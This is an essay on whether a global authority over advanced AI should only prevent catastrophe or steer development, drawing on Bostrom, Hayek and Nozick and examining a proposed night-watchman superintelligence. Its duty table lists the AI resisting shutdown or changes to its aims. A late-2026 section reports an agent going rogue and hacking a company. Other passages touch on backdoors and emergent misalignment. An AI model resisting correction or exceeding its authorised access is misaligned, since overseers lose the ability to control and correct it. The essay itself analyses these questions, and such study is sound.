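# Minimal or comprehensive global oversight of transformative technology

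## What minimal and comprehensive oversight mean

Global oversight of a technology is an arrangement in which states give a common authority some power over how that technology develops. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed an international authority for atomic energy. Much of the debate now concerns advanced AI, and the central question is what states should let a single global authority decide if they could agree on one.

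Advocates of minimal oversight think a global authority should stop wars and other irreversible disasters and leave the rest of development alone. Advocates of comprehensive oversight think the world must also settle how fast AI advances, who benefits and what people use it for. The two sides disagree about scope, the range of matters an authority may decide. The list below describes four scopes, each of which includes everything above it.

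1. Preventing war between states. The Charter of the United Nations already has a rule of this kind: members must refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another's territory or independence.
2. Also blocking specific capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does this for one field. It forbids states to develop or produce biological weapons and leaves peaceful biology alone.
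3. Also setting common rules for ordinary development, such as licences and incident reports. The European Union does some of this within its own market, where its AI Office will receive reports of serious incidents, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing.
4. Also directing the pace of development, the distribution of its benefits and the purposes it serves.

Minimal oversight stops at scope 1 or scope 2. Comprehensive oversight, or steering, reaches scope 3 or scope 4.

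The boundary between scopes 2 and 3 is the hardest to maintain. In biology the same techniques serve medicine and weapons, so enforcing a weapons ban may require inspecting ordinary laboratories. An inspector who may read a company's records but may act only on finding a forbidden capability is still working at scope 2. An authority that licenses every laboratory to catch a few dangerous ones has moved to scope 3. A worldwide halt to AI training is also hard to classify, because its purpose may be to prevent a catastrophe while its effect is to set the pace of the whole field. Classification depends on the power the authority holds, so the scope is 2 if it may stop only systems that show some listed danger and 4 if it may choose the speed of AI development in general.

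Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, give a sense of what scope 4 would involve. They ask what good policy would look like if superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, were on its way. They argue that everyone alive would bear some of the risk of creating it, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, and that fairness therefore entitles her to a share of the gains. They want caution and good safety methods, but also progress quick enough for people now living to enjoy the results, so directing the pace of AI need not mean slowing it. They leave open who would carry all this out. One of their aims, that somebody should be able to take drastic measures in time if nothing else can avert a global catastrophe, needs no more than scope 2.

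### Scope and strength

An authority's scope, or how much it may decide, differs from its strength, or how far it can compel obedience within that scope. In *State-Building*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) drew this distinction for national governments. He plotted scope on a horizontal axis, using a World Bank list of state functions that runs from defence and law and order to industrial policy. He plotted strength on the vertical axis, as the ability to enforce rules, in the last resort by sending someone with a uniform and a gun. He placed the United States high on strength with a fairly limited scope. In his account, Japan and France did more and administered it at least as well, Turkey and Brazil attempted a great deal and did much of it poorly, and Sierra Leone failed even at the little it attempted.

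GSDRC's *The missing dimension of stateness*, a summary of Fukuyama's argument, points out that people often use "strength" when they mean scope. A call for "a strong global authority" over AI could therefore mean one that nobody can defy on a single question, or one with a say in everything.

Fukuyama's account of the 1990s also suggests a risk of minimal oversight. Western advisers urged governments to reduce their functions, but many governments also cut their capacity to enforce, so they performed even the necessary functions worse. The Russian state could not collect income tax or keep order on the streets of Moscow. Negotiators who narrow an AI treaty's scope to win signatures could make the same mistake and lose the inspectors along with the licensing powers. The parallel is loose, since Fukuyama was explaining economic growth in countries that already had a state to weaken.

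Existing institutions provide an example of each combination. The Biological Weapons Convention is narrow and weak. It had 190 states parties by 2025, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. But it lacks verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others comply. *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), a collection of essays from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists this among the treaty's main limitations. Governments are still trying to strengthen the treaty, but procedural deadlock at the end of 2025 kept their working group from adopting a substantive final report. Even so, CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, observed in 2026 that biological weapons have not spread as many commentators feared, and credited the treaty with a major part in that.

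The UN Security Council has a narrow remit, mainly international peace and security, but strong powers within it. The Charter of the United Nations obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can order members to impose economic sanctions or cut communications, and it can authorise military force. But any substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. China and the United States are also the two countries that any AI agreement would most need to bind. The Council has no army and depends on forces that members agree to lend it.

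The UN General Assembly, by contrast, has a wide scope but weak powers. It may discuss any matter within the Charter, from disarmament to health and education, but it can mostly only make recommendations, except on internal business such as the budget.

There is no global example of wide and strong oversight, so the nearest case is regional. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require fixes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to another law firm's briefing, Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's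 first requests for information*. These powers reach scope 3 but do not extend to deciding how fast AI should advance or who should share in the profits. Legal power also does not guarantee capacity. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

### The singleton and the night-watchman state

Arguments about a global authority rely heavily on two ideas from philosophy. One is the singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

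A world government is only one way to meet this definition. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. In Bostrom's view, if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together form the agency. He also thinks a moral code that told its followers to favour one another might qualify, because once enough people followed it and could detect cheats, the rest would find it in their interest to join. However, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

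A singleton doesn't have to manage everything. It could contain many agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent singleton might be almost invisible in daily life while it enforced a few background conditions such as security. Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that every singleton would share the vices of large bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their own powers. He does not say how anyone could be sure in advance that a singleton would lack those vices.

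Bostrom's concept thus specifies how strong an authority must be but leaves its mandate open. This is awkward for minimal oversight, because an authority that could reliably stop any great power from going to war, including against the authority itself, would be close to a singleton even if it did nothing else. The benefits Bostrom expects from a singleton also fall under different scopes. Avoiding arms races belongs to scopes 1 and 2, while avoiding extreme inequality or deliberately changing the evolutionary pressures on a population would take an authority into scope 4.

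Bostrom's main worry is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation at once. In a world of many states, a badly run country may fall behind its rivals, lose people to emigration or copy a better example next door. Under a singleton, these correctives may all be missing. He adds that a singleton might use surveillance and mind control to suppress every internal challenge and last for ever. That would be lock-in, where a regime, a set of values or some other state of affairs becomes practically impossible to reverse.

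The other idea is the night-watchman state. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued that the only justified state is a minimal one, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. It must not force some citizens to help others or ban activities for people's own good. He based this on individual rights, which he thought nobody may violate, even for a larger social benefit.

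Although its duties are modest, this state has to be powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reconstructs the reasoning, which begins with people who have no state and buy protection from competing agencies. In time one agency, or a network of them, comes to dominate. To become a state, it must hold something close to a monopoly on force, which means closing down or supervising its remaining competitors, even honest ones. Nozick answers the charge that this violates the competitors' rights by arguing that the dominant agency may stop people whose methods put its clients at risk, provided it compensates the people it stops. This answer works only if a right is sometimes no more than a claim to compensation, but elsewhere in the book Nozick treats rights as much firmer than that.

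Minimal global oversight would protect states much as Nozick's night-watchman state protects citizens, and *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would give the job to a superintelligent AI. The analogy is imperfect because Nozick's state protects each person against thieves, whereas a global authority at scope 1 would leave thieves to national police. Nozick's rights also belong to persons, so a government that claimed the same protection for itself would need a further argument.

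### Three uses of "restraint"

The word "restraint" can mean three things here. The first is limits on the authority. The Charter of the United Nations, for example, keeps the organisation out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. The second is holding back the technology, as when Bostrom and colleagues list restraint, along with surveillance, among the things it could take to stop a cheap device capable of destroying humanity. The third is a leading state's promise not to exploit its lead. A reader commenting on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* described this idea without using the word, comparing the proposal to a United States that polices the world while committing itself to respect other countries' sovereignty.

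A person can want one of these and reject another. An authority under very tight limits might have only one power, to halt dangerous AI training, but use it fully. A leading state might promise never to coerce its rivals while still building AI as fast as it could.

### AI in late 2026

Public AI models in late 2026 rival specialists at much difficult technical work, though they are not superintelligent in the sense defined above. They also act as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps on a computer with little supervision. In July, Stan reported, an OpenAI agent had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office briefed its advisory forum in November on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm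 elections. Governments that may soon negotiate such a deal must decide what it should cover.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No experiment can compare a world under minimal oversight with one under comprehensive oversight, so the evidence is indirect. Each type of evidence has different weaknesses.

Philosophical argument can show what a position implies and which of its assumptions others might reject, but not whether states would obey an authority or how likely lock-in is. Bostrom's claim that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually is a judgement, supported by a long historical trend towards larger social units.

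Mathematical models make the assumptions explicit and allow proofs of what follows from them, for instance why two states that would both gain from a deal might still fail to make one. The proofs don't show whether real governments have the aims and information assumed in the model.

Case studies of arms control and technical bodies show that something is possible, and often how it came about, but they are poor at separating causes. Biological weapons did not become widespread in the half-century after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Statistical studies of many treaties help by comparing members with non-members. However, governments choose which treaties to join, and those that join might have behaved well anyway. Also, no past treaty has dealt with a technology that might outthink its inspectors.

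Studies of how to design AI agreements address a narrower, more technical question, such as whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run. A good design removes one reason for refusing a deal, but it is not evidence that governments want the deal or that the design would work against someone determined to cheat.

The record of governments' negotiations over AI is evidence of what they want. It shows what they have said, signed and refused under the conditions of the time, but it is a weaker guide to what they would accept after a shock. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars. Someone studying diplomacy in 1913 would have had little reason to expect the League within seven years.

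## Philosophical arguments for preventing only catastrophe

Advocates of minimal oversight can argue from any of four independent premises: that rivals who agree on little else can still agree on survival, that nobody knows enough to plan the development of a whole technology, that there should be room for different ways of life, and that a narrow mandate leaves later generations more choices.

In *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1944) proposed an international authority that could stop states from harming their neighbours but could not tell them how to use their own resources. Its powers would be mainly negative. It would have to be very powerful within its mandate, and the law would have to keep it from using that power for anything else. Hayek blamed the weakness of the League of Nations on the attempt to include the whole world, and thought a smaller and stronger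 League might have kept the peace better.

Even Hayek's minimal authority would overturn economic restrictions that hurt other countries, because he saw no hope of lasting peace if states regained full economic sovereignty. He also doubted that anyone should try to make war impossible everywhere, because the measures required "may well be worse than even war itself". His argument therefore does not by itself support a global authority meant to guarantee peace.

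### Whether rivals can agree on survival

China and the United States want different things from AI, but neither will get what it wants if the two countries destroy each other. A treaty that only prevents mutual destruction does not require either country to give up its other aims.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* offers the American Constitution as a precedent. The states disagreed about the slave trade and how to divide seats in Congress, but they compromised because they preferred almost any union to none. The example also shows that such a bargain may harm people who have no say in it. Enslaved people had no seat at the convention, and the union fought a civil war over slavery within 75 years. The paper suggests that China might demand an exception allowing it to invade Taiwan, and calls this sad but perhaps necessary. A peace negotiated by others would then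 leave the people of Taiwan open to invasion.

Shared fear has also produced less agreement than the premise suggests. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) points out that both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that the nuclear threat was real. Scrapping most of their warheads would have greatly reduced it and saved much of the more than ten trillion dollars that nuclear arms cost the world. Decades of effort brought only limited disarmament because, Bostrom argues, nobody could enforce a treaty or compel the two sides to accept a compromise.

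Advanced AI might make agreement easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that economic growth would remove scarcity as a source of conflict and that AI would help monitor arms control. But much of this help would arrive with advanced AI, and rivals racing to build it need an agreement before then.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

Hayek's best-known argument supports the premise that nobody could direct a whole technology well. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that economists had misunderstood the problem a society faces. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind knew all the resources, techniques and preferences involved, but no mind does. Much of this knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which cargo ship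 is about to leave half empty. People on the spot know these things, but a central office working from statistics doesn't, because statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality.

Hayek used tin as an example of how people manage without a planner. If a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises. Users all over the world then economise on tin, turn to substitutes, and economise on the substitutes too. They don't need to know why tin has become scarce, and hardly any of them do.

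An authority that directed the purposes of AI would face a severe form of Hayek's problem. A nurse or farmer who finds a new use for a model knows things about the work that no global office knows. By the time a report reaches the office, a newer model may have replaced the old one. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change, so his argument should apply more strongly to a field that changes from month to month.

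He also conceded that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose them. This supports minimal oversight, because preventing catastrophe depends heavily on scientific knowledge, such as how a pathogen spreads or what a model can do. Experts might therefore recognise a dangerous capability even though they could never plan an economy.

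The argument is weaker against some forms of steering than others. Prices usually leave out risks to people outside the sale, so a market may give nobody a reason to slow down. Policies also differ in how much local knowledge they require. Deciding which industries may use AI, and for what, requires an enormous amount. Taxing AI profits and sending everyone an equal payment requires much less, and the recipients can still act on what they know. Limiting the pace of development falls in between, because whoever sets the limit has to weigh a danger against benefits scattered across millions of users.

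Hayek was writing about human minds. A superintelligent planner might follow millions of local situations at once, which would remove part of his objection, but it would have to watch people very closely. It would also still need their cooperation, since Hayek thought some knowledge is useful only when the person who has it takes part in the decision.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

Even a planner who knew everything might be wrong to impose one plan, because people want different lives. *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (Thousand Nations, 2009) explains the thought experiment Nozick used to argue this in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Someone imagines a world and the people in it. Any of those people can, without difficulty or loss, leave and create a world they like better, and the first world goes on without them. This continues until some worlds are stable, meaning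 that none of their inhabitants can imagine a world they would rather live in.

Since people differ, Nozick expected the nearest real equivalent to be many communities side by side within a libertarian framework, each free to adopt any rules its members accepted. Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the examples of a kibbutz, a community based on private property and one that puts a particular form of worship at the centre of public life. Nozick allowed that there might be no capitalist institutions at all. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the state would stop communities from attacking one another and protect each person's right to leave. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) contends that his account of how a minimal state might rightfully arise fails at every step,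 but Nozick meant this argument to stand on its own, so it could hold even if that account fails.

Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* describes the search for a good community as a process of discovery, which brings Nozick close to Hayek. If nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit people, they have to try several.

Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), published on the same blog two days later, concedes that, unlike in the thought experiment, moving is expensive, communities affect their neighbours, and somebody has to settle disputes. Each difficulty gives the authority more to do. The effects on neighbours matter most where the technology is dangerous, since carelessness in one community's laboratory could start an epidemic in all the others. According to Natural Rights Libertarian, the political theorist Chandran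 Kukathas goes further and denies that Nozick's framework is equivalent to a minimal state.

Applying the framework to states creates another problem, because a global authority at scope 1 would not protect individuals who want to leave. A government could keep its people inside its borders without breaking any rule against war. If the authority guaranteed everyone's right to leave, it would be regulating migration, which goes well beyond peacekeeping.

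Being able to leave also protects people from their rulers. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) imagines superintelligent AIs that are stronger than humans and want to take what humans have. If people can move between rival AIs, each AI has a reason to take less, because people will leave if it takes too much. A single global overseer would remove this check, which is similar to what Bostrom feared about a singleton.

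### Choices for later generations

People today understand little of what superintelligence would make possible. Their descendants may understand much more, which is a reason to leave the large decisions to them. The researcher who argued for a night-watchman authority set out to write something like a constitution for a future world government, then concluded that people with far better AI advisers could settle that later. Until then, an authority that only kept the peace would allow a "long reflection", a period in which humanity thinks carefully before doing anything irreversible.

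Hayek accepted that people can prevent the abuse of power only by limiting it in ways that will sometimes prevent its use for good purposes too.

But a question can be settled even if an authority leaves it alone. Companies and governments go on acting, and the first to seize a resource or entrench a regime may decide the matter for everyone who comes later. People could also lose influence through gradual disempowerment, in which they hand over work and decisions to AI in many small, peaceful steps. A rule against war would not stop this. An authority that wanted to keep the future open might have to intervene often.

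### The night-watchman superintelligence

The proposal for a night-watchman ASI (artificial superintelligence) is the fullest recent version of the minimal position, and its list of duties shows how quickly a minimal role can expand. An AI alignment researcher wrote it after a week at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were considering a very similar idea in 2022.

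The plan assumes that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, that the last stretch will take only a year or two, and that researchers have largely solved alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its builders intend. Even then, the researcher expects great danger. If many people control powerful AI, a small group could release an engineered virus. If one country controls it, a rival might start a nuclear war to avoid domination. A leading state or coalition would therefore build a superintelligence with the narrow purpose of keeping world peace, and leave ordinary crimes to national police.

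The table sorts its duties by the four scopes set out at the start.

| Duty | What the AI would do | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the peace | Warn a state that is preparing an invasion and, if it persists, destroy its weapons without injuring anyone | 1 |
| Prevent mass killing | Stop genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, with as little surveillance as possible | 2 |
| Prevent competing superintelligences | Block training runs, or audit the AIs they produce | 2, but close to 4 |
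| Protect itself | Resist shutdown or changes to its aims, except through agreed procedures | Any |
| Hold back claims to space | Stop countries from colonising regions that they have claimed too early | 4 |
| Prevent lock-in | Stop a regime from using AI to make itself permanent | 2 or 4 |
| Police negotiations | Stop extortion and other "underhanded" tactics between states | At least 3 |

Only the first two duties fit comfortably within minimal oversight. To avoid holding back AI permanently, the watchman would keep improving itself, or build stronger versions of itself, to raise the level of capability it could safely allow others. It might fund this by taking part in the world economy. It would then determine how fast every other AI developer could advance while doing business in the economy it guards.

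The duty about space concerns ownership. The researcher imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other great powers parts of Canada and receives all of the Milky Way except Earth. Such a treaty should not bind anyone now, because its signatories did not represent later generations and did not know what they were giving away. The watchman should likewise stop a country such as Singapore from sending probes to a part of space it had bought from other countries.

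Nozick's own theory of property gives this rule little support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a person could acquire an unowned thing through the right kind of act, provided that others were left no worse off or were compensated. He never specified which acts those were, but sending a probe to an empty star system and putting the system to use might well qualify.

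Lock-in is harder to classify. Permanent tyranny is an irreversible disaster, so an advocate of minimal oversight can reasonably put its prevention at scope 2. But the watchman would have to judge how states govern themselves to tell a permanent tyranny from an ordinary dictatorship. The researcher's example for negotiations is an American threat to publish drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Publishing the drawings involves no force, so the watchman would need a theory of fair bargaining to forbid the threat, and states disagree deeply about what is fair.

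The researcher claims that some version of the plan would win enough support that no major power would try to stop it, that it would protect humanity in the short run, and that it would lock in almost nothing. The claim about support rests on the common interest in peace and on AI's help in finding compromises. The claim about protection is the most secure if one grants the assumptions, because the watchman would be by far the most capable AI and would make sure it stayed that way. But that permanent superiority is itself close to lock-in. The researcher responds with an intuition that a limited role leaves the large decisions to others.

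To check the watchman, rival powers would first agree on a written specification of its duties, similar to the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They would then need enough access to the training process to confirm that the builders had used this specification and had not hidden a backdoor. The researcher thinks it is realistic to hope for something about half as good, where the powers mostly trust the process. Even if the checks succeed, they would cover only the first version. The watchman would go on to improve itself or build stronger versions, which people might be unable to inspect.

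If there were too little trust, an American watchman could oversee China while a Chinese one oversaw the United States, or separate AIs could decide on an action, confirm that it was within the mandate, and carry it out. Another fallback is a watchman that relied on diplomacy alone. If nobody fully trusted AI to be aligned, states could use a conventional treaty under which they would build stronger AI gradually and in view of one another.

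The specification would leave some cases unclear. A panel of people, AIs or people with AI assistance could settle them, as courts interpret statutes, or the watchman could predict what such a panel would agree on. The watchman could also work out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength, but this would favour the strong in every unclear case.

Changing the watchman's goals, or retiring it, would take a consensus of the world's major powers. The researcher wants to avoid naming the United States and China in the rules, since neither may matter much in a hundred years. The UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council, and any amendment needs the consent of all five, which makes the list hard to change. But if the rules name no countries, someone must decide which powers count as major, and each of those would hold a veto over reform.

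### Objections to the night watchman

The most damaging objection, made in the first comment under *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, is that banning war would change what states can win in peaceful negotiations. What each side can demand depends on what it will have if the talks fail, known as its BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". War is the last resort in world politics today, and it shapes bargains even when nobody fights, as James Fearon's bargaining model of war shows formally. A state with a large army and a small economy can win concessions because its neighbours fear it. If the watchman bans war, that state loses its leverage and a rich, weakly armed neighbour gains.

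Banning war is therefore not neutral between states, and somebody has to decide what happens when talks fail under the ban. The commenter suggests that on Earth the fallback could be present property rights without war. That would preserve borders set by earlier wars, but everyone knows where those borders are. Space has no such starting point, because nobody owns it yet. A great power that disliked the proposed fallback might prefer to have no watchman.

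The commenter also suggested, as a partial reply, that if peace brings large enough gains, the powers can probably find a division that leaves each better off. But they would then have to settle the hard questions at the start, and postponing them was one of the main attractions of a narrow mandate.

Other commenters attacked the idea of a clear rule against aggression. One asked what the watchman should do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to make arrests, or if a persecuted minority tried to secede from a state that was killing its members. Another doubted that any major nation would give up the option of invading as a last resort, and thought the duties about space and bargaining would wreck the plan for no benefit. This commenter noted that the rest of the world almost completely ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands between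 them.

The researcher could reply that other countries were able to ignore the Treaty of Tordesillas because Spain and Portugal lacked the strength to enforce it everywhere. If a watchman protected existing property against force, an absurd early claim might last forever. The rule about space may therefore be necessary, but only because the watchman would be so effective at its basic task.

Several comments concerned trust. Powerful actors have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when they could have found some, and one commenter asked why they would defer to an AI judge. Another cited emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can change its conduct much more widely. This commenter inferred that a watchman would have values beyond its mandate, which would make it politically partial, and so favoured dividing the work among several AIs. A third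 critic thought a global monopoly on violence came alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and preferred watchmen with separate jurisdictions and free movement between them, so that people could leave a watchman's control.

A more modest version would confine the watchman to weapons that copy themselves, such as engineered viruses, and to AIs that might overpower it. This would drop most of the contested duties but would not make the surveillance much lighter, as an exchange in the comments showed. One commenter suggested that investigators who enforced a single ban could search more widely than the police, because they would have no other use for what they found. An AI inspector could even have its memory wiped after each search. The reply was that nobody should believe such a promise by default, and that governments would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes.

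### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gives the best reason to think that preventing catastrophe could require a great deal of power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes humanity's not having drawn one yet to luck, and notes that we cannot uninvent a technology.

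Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

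Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

- **Type-1, "easy nukes".** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a few malicious people are enough to devastate civilisation.
- **Type-2a, "safe first strike".** States or other powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it, for example because whoever strikes first can destroy the enemy's whole arsenal. A race in which AI developers launch unsafe systems for fear of losing their lead could also belong here.
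- **Type-2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each gain from an act that does slight harm, and the harms add up to a disaster.
- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets".** A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who are cooperating well go ahead because they have misjudged it. The name refers to an imagined physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter.

In the "easy nukes" case, Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb could have been made from a battery, some metal and a piece of glass. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret. The American government might have closed every physics department, but physicists would have tried to guess why,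 and scientists abroad would have found the answer anyway. In Bostrom's optimistic version, once the first cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and executed people for possessing it.

Punishment cannot solve this problem, because some people do not care whether they get caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one in a million people are like this, which would be over 8,000 in a world of about eight billion.

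Making people kinder would not help much either. Nobody knows how many malicious people a future black ball would require. The number could be one or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people lowers its base-10 logarithm by only 0.3, which is 5 to 10 percent of the range if the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude. Bostrom estimates the resulting reduction in risk at 5 or 10 percent.

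Bostrom's general remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. His example is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost US$140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world economic output. With today's population, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the cost might fall to $140 per person but does not derive that figure from a design. He adds that the savings from reduced crime could exceed the expense.

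Type-2a, where states themselves are the danger, calls for a global authority that can forbid the destructive use and inspect as intrusively as necessary. Policing within states would not solve it. Some dangers need both kinds of control. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country without adequate surveillance would endanger everybody. Bostrom compares a country that refused such surveillance on privacy grounds, even constitutional ones, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Neither remedy would help much against Type-0, since the people in charge would approve the fatal step themselves.

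He would let the authority use this power only to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to resolve disputes that could devastate civilisation. His argument gives no reason to make states cooperate on anything else, so in principle the mandate can stay at scope 2. But an authority that recorded everyone's daily life would also hold much of the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central planner could collect. This would remove one of the main practical obstacles to steering everything, leaving only the authority's own rules to restrain it.

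### Abuse of surveillance and the defensive alternative

Critics of universal surveillance fear that its operators would misuse it, and Bostrom agrees with much of their case. He says the system could help entrench the kind of bad singleton he warned of in 2005, and that an intolerant majority could use it to hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. He also expects that after losing a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

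Bostrom objects to the compromise of waiting until a specific danger appears, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days before the attack. Governments could build the system early and leave it largely unused, but he admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes a 2013 warning by Julian Sanchez about home cameras that officials may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would remain available to any later government that wanted to misuse them. As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and releasing only the information that an investigation needs, but he leaves open how likely this is to work.

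The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is moving the world towards "easy nukes" and stressed the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. The disagreement is partly about where the burden of proof lies. Bostrom thinks a modest chance of a black ball matters a lot because the loss would be so great. A critic can say the same about a modest chance of permanent tyranny, and nobody has measured either probability.

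A different response is to make attacks less effective, so that society has less need to watch everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for this in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He wanted developers to speed up technologies that favour defence, including protection against epidemics, secure software and better ways of checking information. He argued that where defence is easy, people can be safe without handing power to a central protector.

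In 2002 Bostrom proposed a related principle, "differential technological development", which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. He recommends better air filtration and monitoring of disease outbreaks, and advises against work on laser methods of enriching uranium. But he does not think the principle can replace surveillance and global governance in every case. Defence against some weapons, possibly including nuclear weapons, may stay harder than attack however far technology advances. Applying the principle also requires knowing which inventions are dangerous before anyone makes them, whereas in the simplest version of the urn metaphor nobody knows a ball's colour until it is drawn.

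Defensive technology therefore supports minimal oversight most strongly where it is feasible and cheap. Cleaning indoor air would reduce the spread of many airborne pathogens, including ones that no inspector had thought to forbid, without requiring anyone to wear a camera. Putting defence first still influences the order in which technologies arrive, but private funders and engineers can do that without any global authority. An international body with the power to decide which technologies to speed up and which to delay would be working at scope 4.

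## Philosophical arguments for active steering

The central claim of people who want comprehensive oversight is that the world could still go badly even if a global authority prevented every war and engineered plague. Competition might favour ways of life that nobody values. People might lose control of their economies and governments without anyone attacking them. Even a safe and prosperous world might be far worse than it could have been.

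### What competition selects for

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom applied the logic of natural selection to the far future. Some strategies bring people, companies and machines resources faster than others, and those who follow the faster strategies can use the resources to expand or copy themselves. If nobody limits this, the fastest growers will eventually hold almost everything, whether or not their lives contain anything of value.

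People enjoy music, jokes and friendship because evolution happened to favor creatures that do. Bostrom saw no guarantee that such traits would remain advantageous once minds could run as software and be copied at will. In one of his scenarios, these minds replace their own faculties one by one with more efficient modules from outside suppliers, until the economy is full of intelligent activity and nobody is conscious. In another, they stay conscious but do only repetitive work, because leisure no longer helps them compete. Neither scenario involves violence. Bostrom concluded that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such an outcome, by changing which traits succeed. That would be steering at scope 4, and he thought it would require a singleton.

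The argument is starkest for space colonization. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) imagines "seeds" that each land near a star, grow into a colony and launch more seeds towards stars further out. Because nothing travels faster than light, settlers who linger cannot catch up with those ahead. After enough rounds, everyone at the leading edge descends from colonists who put speed before everything else, whatever the first settlers wanted.

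This result depends on Hanson's stated assumption that nobody can enforce property rights over untouched stars. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Property rights might therefore be enough. A global authority would have to enforce them, but it would not have to decide what anyone did with a star.

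Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they travel in short hops. If settlers instead crossed very long distances in a few stages, competition would have much less time to change them.

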